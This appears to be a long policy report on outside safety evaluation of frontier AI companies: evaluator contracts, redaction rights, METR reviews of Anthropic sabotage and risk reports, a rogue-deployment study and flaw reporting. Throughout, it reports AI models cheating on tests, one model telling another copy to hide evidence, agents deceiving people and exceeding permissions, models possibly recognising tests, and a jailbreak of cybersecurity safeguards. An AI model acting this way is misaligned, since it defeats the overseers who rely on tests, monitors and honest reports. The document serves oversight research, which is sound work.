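OpenAI said in 2025 that its standard practice is to offer all outside assessors compensation, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It also said that some assessors decline and that payment never depends on the result. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR had a similar arrangement for its autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

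A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still put pressure on an evaluator that hopes to be hired again. Evaluators that refuse payment avoid that pressure, but they then need donors and still depend on the company for access. The company could decline to invite them back after a critical report.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable because deep access carries security risks, but a company with this power could also keep out its most persistent critics and give security as the reason. Transluce could help readers judge whether this has happened by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on what grounds, without naming them.

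Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand how evaluations can go wrong, and it rules out anyone who holds equity in the company or depends on it financially. Gyges argues that METR still falls short of real independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

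The comparison with accountants raises a fair concern, but the field is small, and excluding everyone who knows someone at a frontier company would remove many qualified people. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take the ties into account. Gyges' other objections, that METR had too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, are harder to answer. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks for the autumn assessment. The six-person team increases its capacity, but METR still works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank supervisor has legal powers.

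Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the idea. He took the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. Even so, a possible buyer has influence over an evaluator that a one-time customer would not. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it has reviewed.

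### Redaction and delay

Evaluators' rights to publish have improved since 2025. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released that November required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. This let OpenAI block any publication, though it said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The contract also treated outputs from unreleased models as confidential, including those from snapshots that never reached the public. Its own terms were confidential too, so an assessor couldn't freely explain to readers how the contract restricted its report.

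The 2026 agreements mostly let AI companies control particular information in a report instead of approving the whole report. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it publish its conclusions on safety without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI sees its report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable.

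Even these powers are broad, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic's right to redact the autumn assessment, for example, covered any non-public information. Like METR in that assessment, Transluce and Apollo have the right to explain how a company's restrictions affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. They help readers distinguish between conclusions the evaluator could not fully document and conclusions for which it had little evidence.

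Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets its staff study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bars them from publishing results about internal-only models. If they found that such a model deceived its users while the released models did not, the public report would have to leave that out, even though companies embed evaluators partly to catch such problems before release. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company should still see them.

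Agreements also need to settle who else may read an unredacted report. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's autumn assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused for the same competitive reasons that Anthropic had given for the redactions, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. A clause allowing confidential disclosure to public bodies could protect commercial information while still letting those bodies see it.

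Companies may also want time to fix problems before a finding becomes public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give developers this time. The delay helps when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but if it is open-ended, the report could come too late to be useful. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a two-month delay could have held back a finding about the first model until people were moving to the second. A fixed deadline, extended only for specific dangers, would reduce that problem.

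### What evaluators may use from conversations with staff

Employees can tell evaluators which records matter and where official accounts are incomplete. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff for its autumn assessment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI limits Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees and how Apollo can use them. Apollo may talk freely with a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. To publish information from an employee, Apollo must either establish it independently or obtain a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

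Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo can ask for the system's records and, if they show the gap, cite them in publishing the finding. If the records don't exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that it couldn't confirm whether monitoring was continuous, but it can't repeat the engineer's account.

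The rule is defensible because employees may misremember events or know only part of a story, and requiring corroboration would reduce evaluators' mistakes. A formal statement from the company also gives readers something they can later hold it to. But attestation matters most when there is no other record, and OpenAI would then be deciding whether to confirm or withhold evidence about its own conduct. A better rule might let evaluators publish an uncorroborated account if they label it clearly, protect the employee's identity and print the company's reply beside it.

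### Appeals

Under its terms, Transluce can escalate disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions. Its staff go first to their contact at OpenAI, and can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If this is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

This is much better than leaving each decision to the manager whose work is under review. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, but it belongs to the board of the foundation that controls the company, so it isn't an outside arbitrator. A six-week review also leaves little time for appeals. If Transluce asked for an extra model in its second week and waited three weeks for an answer, it would have about one week left to test the model. Agreements for reviews this short need deadlines for replies as well as a list of people to appeal to.

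### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Before the companies announced these agreements, evaluators and researchers had published their own demands in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It appeared on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, organisations that stood to benefit from better terms, also signed in a personal capacity.

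The letter's first condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts and have no other significant commercial business with the company. They may accept payment, provided it doesn't depend on what they find. Transluce's terms largely meet this condition, apart from their limits on publication. Goodfire's role fits less easily because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

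The Forum also wants several evaluation organisations with different expertise to take part, and to be free to report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. OpenAI's four pilots provide more variety than one team could. Anthropic gave employee-like access only to METR, but it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

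The letter would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Under the Forum's wording, a company would have to explain which interest a sentence threatened. A right to remove any non-public information is much broader, because the company would not have to give such a reason. Transluce's ban on results about internal-only models is also hard to reconcile with the transparency condition, since it covers a whole category of findings regardless of whether a particular result would harm anyone.

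The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits, when they use reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. It would also require funding they can rely on in those cases. Large donations in 2026 gave METR some financial security, but they do not protect its access. Transluce's published terms include a route for complaints but no promise that OpenAI will continue the relationship after a critical report.

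Finally, evaluators should have as much access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to speak candidly with relevant staff one to one. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this. At OpenAI, Apollo's list of approved employees falls short, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

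The letter cites the AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluations, as an example of how to turn such demands into common terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters, and Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other evaluators do the same, readers can more easily compare restrictions across companies, and evaluators negotiating new agreements can cite terms that another company has already accepted.

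### OpenAI's principles for assessors

OpenAI published its own account on 22 September, four days after the Forum's letter. The document, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, sets out four areas to assess and seven principles for doing so. It first defines two terms. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should include its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must describe the remaining uncertainty and risk.

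These definitions help set a useful scope. Apollo's claims about subversion are specific enough for an evaluator to look for counterexamples, whereas "our model is safe" is too vague to test. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence for a safety case is sound, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception or attempts to get round restrictions. It also wants them to test safeguards with grey-box access and to test AI agents under realistic operating conditions.

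According to the document, access should let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions and identify risks it may have missed. The pilots only partly allow this. METR can choose its own priorities within a large training run, and Transluce can bring some of its own tests. But OpenAI selects the models and records that Transluce sees, approves its staff and decides whether to widen its access. An evaluator may have trouble finding a risk OpenAI overlooked if the evidence is outside the material OpenAI thought relevant.

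The principles also cover internal deployment, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI could close this gap by letting evaluators publish a short conclusion about such a model's risks without revealing its design or performance. For example, evaluators could state that the model had tried to evade monitoring, which would alert the public to the problem without telling competitors much.

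### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of what Altman had promised. Von Arx described the assessors' scopes as "very narrow" and said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx pointed out that an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues would not have normal employee access.

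OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list and can use a formal process to obtain statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims.

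A narrow scope has some advantages. METR may learn more by examining one large training run closely than by looking quickly at everything OpenAI does. Access to Slack would also expose evaluators to private conversations and trade secrets that have little to do with their task. But Slack messages could reveal incidents that were never formally recorded, which is especially relevant to Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

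Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and praised the choice of evaluators, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support both judgements. OpenAI has engaged credible outsiders to investigate important questions, which plausibly satisfies the Accord, but it has not provided the employee-like access Altman endorsed in September, at least in this first phase. OpenAI could still meet the commitment, since Transluce expects a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, although the two organisations have not settled the details.

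### The dismissed researchers

The rules about talking to evaluators became more contentious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, two weeks after the Forum's letter. The researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Koch, Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach.

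OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. They denied this in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report of that day, says they addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been integral to the job. The next day OpenAI said that it had investigated, that there had been a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

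Wang described accidentally opening an executive's email, which an IT error had left available, and reporting it within minutes. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on a commitment among companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. All three researchers said their dealings with outsiders had stayed within the mandates of their jobs.

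Koch treats the dismissals as evidence that voluntary oversight lets a company share only what it wants. OpenAI's public statements do not include enough evidence to test its accusation, and the researchers' denials do not establish what they shared or what their managers had authorised. A company is entitled to act against employees who leak secrets, even to a safety organisation. But if the three were doing what their roles required, other staff would learn from the dismissals that cooperating with evaluators is risky.

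OpenAI's approved lists could make this less ambiguous, because employees on them know they may talk to the assessors. But staff who are not on a list may become more reluctant to come forward, especially if Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. The Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but don't explicitly protect employees who help them. An agreement could protect these employees by stating what they may share, giving them a confidential channel to the evaluators, and barring the company from disciplining anyone who uses it in good faith.

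## What outside reviews have found

METR has written many of the most detailed public reviews of frontier developers, so lessons drawn from these reviews depend heavily on one organisation's methods and its relations with the companies it reviews.

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of a report that it thought its policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which they defined as a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

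METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of how outsiders checked this conclusion. Anthropic had listed nine ways a model might set up a catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code or tampering with the training data of later models. Its case against all nine relied on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

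METR spent about ten weeks on the review. It read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic used to place Opus 4 below a higher autonomy threshold. METR had also measured these models on its own software tasks, so it did not rely entirely on Anthropic for evidence of their capabilities.

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it expected its conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. Another was that METR had enough access to draw out roughly the best performance anyone inside the company had seen. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen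 them. It managed only one interview before publication, with an employee who volunteered. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, though one person is a very small sample.

The checklist exposed a mistake. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, which would mislead anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that this answer might be wrong. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

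This correction strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that a model unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks would reveal any dangerous motive. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn during training to behave well whenever a situation resembled a test, without writing anything about it, much as a driver slows down on seeing a police car without thinking about it. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

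Anthropic's report improved during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR found the redactions reasonable on balance, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence on how Opus 4 compared with earlier models. Anthropic then stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute. METR could not directly verify that estimate.

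### The same verdict on Opus 4.6, with more doubts

Early in 2026, Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR also reviewed the new version.

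| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's first verdict | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree |

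Nobody disputed that Anthropic's tests had found no dangerous goals, but this is reassuring only if the tests would probably have found such goals had they existed. METR doubted that they would, because Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models to be able to recognise as artificial. It wanted Anthropic to measure how often models did so and how this changed their behaviour.

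METR also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and its method for detecting cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This misbehaviour is mild compared with a plan to seize power, but an assessment that misses it might also miss something worse.

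METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, three of them first said it was likely that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could be done within three months. The five may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

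METR said it would have been less confident in its overall verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, but it only became available after launch. A reviewer with the same documents before release would have had weaker grounds for reaching the same verdict.

Anthropic's revised report addressed two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of possible misalignment, and METR had objected that other stages of training could also cause it. But METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still contains both major objections, because they called for new tests and measurements that Anthropic could not produce in the week between METR's draft and the revised report. METR (2026) recommends starting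 with its review of the original version. An appendix to each review explains how the two differ.

### Why METR agreed in August but was not reassured

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, as Constantin reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

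The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible because a model could cause a catastrophe of this kind only if it pursued a harmful aim, was capable of carrying it out, and got past the safeguards. If it isn't capable enough, the risk is low even if nobody knows what it would try to do or whether the safeguards would stop it.

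Evidence about ability is also easier to interpret. Staff see a model make mistakes every day on long projects. A model could fail on purpose, but it would have to do so consistently across a great deal of ordinary work. Good behaviour in tests is more ambiguous, because a well-aligned model and a misaligned one that recognised the tests could produce the same results. On safeguards, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report.

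Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about as "very unlikely". But if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Much of the company's case therefore depends on the alignment evidence, which METR found least convincing.

Anthropic also listed as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A low-risk verdict based on a model's limited ability could therefore become outdated with the next model, even if nothing went wrong with the last one. To replace such verdicts, developers would need alignment tests that work on models capable of serious harm. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had suggested a step towards this, setting aside some test methods that nobody may use to improve the model. A good result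 on those tests would be less likely to mean that the company had trained the model to pass them.

### Four companies at once

Reviewers of a written case mostly react to evidence the company has chosen and arranged. Cotra argues that outside investigators should instead produce much more evidence of their own, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was closer to this approach. METR investigated whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

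METR assessed each company as a whole so that it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals without waiting for a new product. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

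The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more editorial independence than some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval.

METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the means as considerable but uneven. Agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as it was easy to check whether the work was right. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, acting stealthily and predicting what an adversary would do. METR tested them on several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

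METR collected incidents as evidence of motive from system cards, its own tests and the companies' private disclosures. It gave little weight to scenarios that researchers had constructed to provoke misbehaviour. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The motive it found was therefore mostly a willingness to break rules to get a job done, which is still a problem if one of the rules is that a human must approve what the agent does.

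METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. The most advanced models also needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so people reading it had a good chance of noticing a complicated plan.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

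### What good relations cost

The pilot's terms make it harder to judge how far to trust these conclusions. A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. Readers know that four companies took part but not whether a fifth started and then withdrew. A company would have most reason to leave if its private report was bad, so the public report could make the industry look safer than it was even if every sentence was accurate.

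METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. As a result, it accepted the silent exit, set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

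Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is normal scientific practice. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because customers and regulators would want to know which company had the weakest protections. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a pilot that ranked them might have had fewer participants or none. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Because METR acknowledged the redactions, readers can allow for some missing detail, though they can't know how much.

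### Tests before release

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a usable measurement of its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating (METR, 2026).

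| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR could learn little from the tasks that remained, because leaving out the cheating had removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The range in the middle row therefore runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

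METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR's independent tests contributed little to it and would not have corrected OpenAI's scores if those had been misleading.

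METR also took some reassurance from incidents, disclosed to it by OpenAI, in which the model cheated and concealed what it had done. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively and for not training against the chain of thought, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

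This argument is plausible, but catching careless misbehaviour doesn't show that one would catch careful misbehaviour. The model was also not always open about what it was doing, since in some of the incidents it told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The amount of observed misbehaviour would therefore not settle whether a model could avoid detection. METR thought that a traditional test before release could not settle this either, because the answer requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

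METR (2026) tried to quickly establish an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models in Anthropic's August risk report. METR's agreement that those models posed low risk therefore relied on limits to their abilities that its tests could not find.

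By September, METR was testing narrower claims. It had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 to examine whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether the new model would do so now (METR, 2026). It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment.

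Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model was far from substituting for the company's researchers and that external testing was consistent with this. The statement is fair, but readers could easily take it to mean that an outsider had checked whether the model was below the threshold. METR had said it was not checking this.

METR used similar methods on Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research. These observations dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. When METR published them in November, it directed readers to its much deeper assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

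The companies also had some control over the wording of these summaries. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and METR signed off on the final versions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

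### A check on method, and an exchange between rivals

METR was among the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its recommendations in October 2025 together with OpenAI's follow-up. A review like this can improve an experiment before the developer relies on the result, but it provides little independent evidence about the models because the developer still runs the tests.

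In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoided many factual errors by declining to answer, refusing up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests.

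The exchange showed that competitors could cooperate on testing, and each company saw how its models did on tests it had not designed. But it was a weak form of independent review. Each company had a commercial interest in the comparison and knew its own models better than its rival's. The models had also been public for weeks or months, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

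### Problems the developers had missed

Outside reviewers have found fewer dramatic surprises than one might expect, and in some of the clearest cases the developer found the problem itself after a reviewer asked for something. The error about pressure on the chain of thought came to light this way, as did a security incident that Anthropic had overlooked. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models reaching real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR and which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

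The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it when METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model in March. METR had drawn some confidence from the lack of major incidents since the model's public launch. This incident doesn't contradict that, because it happened before the launch, during a test. But it shows that a company can have a serious incident in its records for seven months without noticing, so a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if the company has searched for them thoroughly.

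METR used its own tasks to find some of the cheating that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 had missed. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Outside testers working inside AI companies also found gaps in the monitoring of AI agents, some of which the companies then closed.

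### Facts the developers knew but had not published

Anthropic gave METR information about Opus 4.6 that was not in its public report. It had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed on 4% of them. A basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also gave more details of the model's tendency to acquire access keys for software services, and said this behaviour had no clear source.

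Another disclosure made the model look less dangerous. Anthropic had published a worrying score on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. The case suggests that companies may leave things out because they haven't yet corrected a published result, as well as to make themselves look better.

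METR was able to publish all of these facts, so its review gave the public information as well as an opinion. METR could publish less in the *Frontier Risk Report*, where companies removed some of the supporting detail. Anthropic redacted METR's later assessment of research speed much more heavily.

### Conclusions the reviewers confirmed

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of risk in all three of its reviews of the company's reports on sabotage and misalignment. Its pre-release tests also broadly supported the developers' own views. This agreement could mean that evaluators who need to be invited back avoid unwelcome conclusions, or the developers may have been right that the models of the time could not cause a catastrophe on their own. METR did openly criticise the developers' reasoning. In May 2026, for example, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion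 about the risks of automated research. It also expressed doubts in November about whether Anthropic's models were still below the early warning threshold.

METR's agreement in 2025 that the risk was low adds more to Anthropic's own estimate than the same conclusion from Jurkovic and colleagues in October 2026, even though the later review was much more critical. METR had its own measurements of Opus 4, written answers to its checklist and a corrected account of the training, so it had several chances to discover that Anthropic was wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report. They found many weaknesses in its argument but had little chance of discovering a fact that Anthropic had left out or did not know.

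## Reporting and repairing the vulnerabilities found

Testers who find a way past a safeguard need to report it to someone who can fix it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an AI system's safety or security policies, whether or not anyone has been harmed. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The reporting systems collect different information, and the organisations that run them often don't share the reports.

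Ideally, the person who finds a flaw writes a report that lets others reproduce it, someone grades its severity, and every affected developer hears about it. The developers then repair their safeguards, the finder tests the repair, and the public gets an account of what happened. In June 2026, a flaw in Claude Fable 5 went through most of this process in about three weeks, and the people involved disagreed from the start.

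### A report that others can reproduce

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, they also got it to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

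Outsiders could not judge the evidence behind that decision. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, records that Anthropic spoke only of "verbal evidence", while the administration described its source as a highly credible partner. With a reproducible report, both sides could have run the same test.

A vulnerability report should include the inputs, the outputs and the exact system the finder used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is not enough to identify the system. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, Anthropic's API or other companies' products. A model may also respond differently to the same input, so the finder should record how many attempts failed and how many worked.

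The forms in the 12 systems have between 7 and 53 fields. A long form helps the developer sort reports quickly but discourages people from filing them. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, that has six required fields and shows other questions based on the early answers. A well-meaning reporter could also break the law by attaching child sexual abuse material to a report, and only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

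### How serious the flaw is

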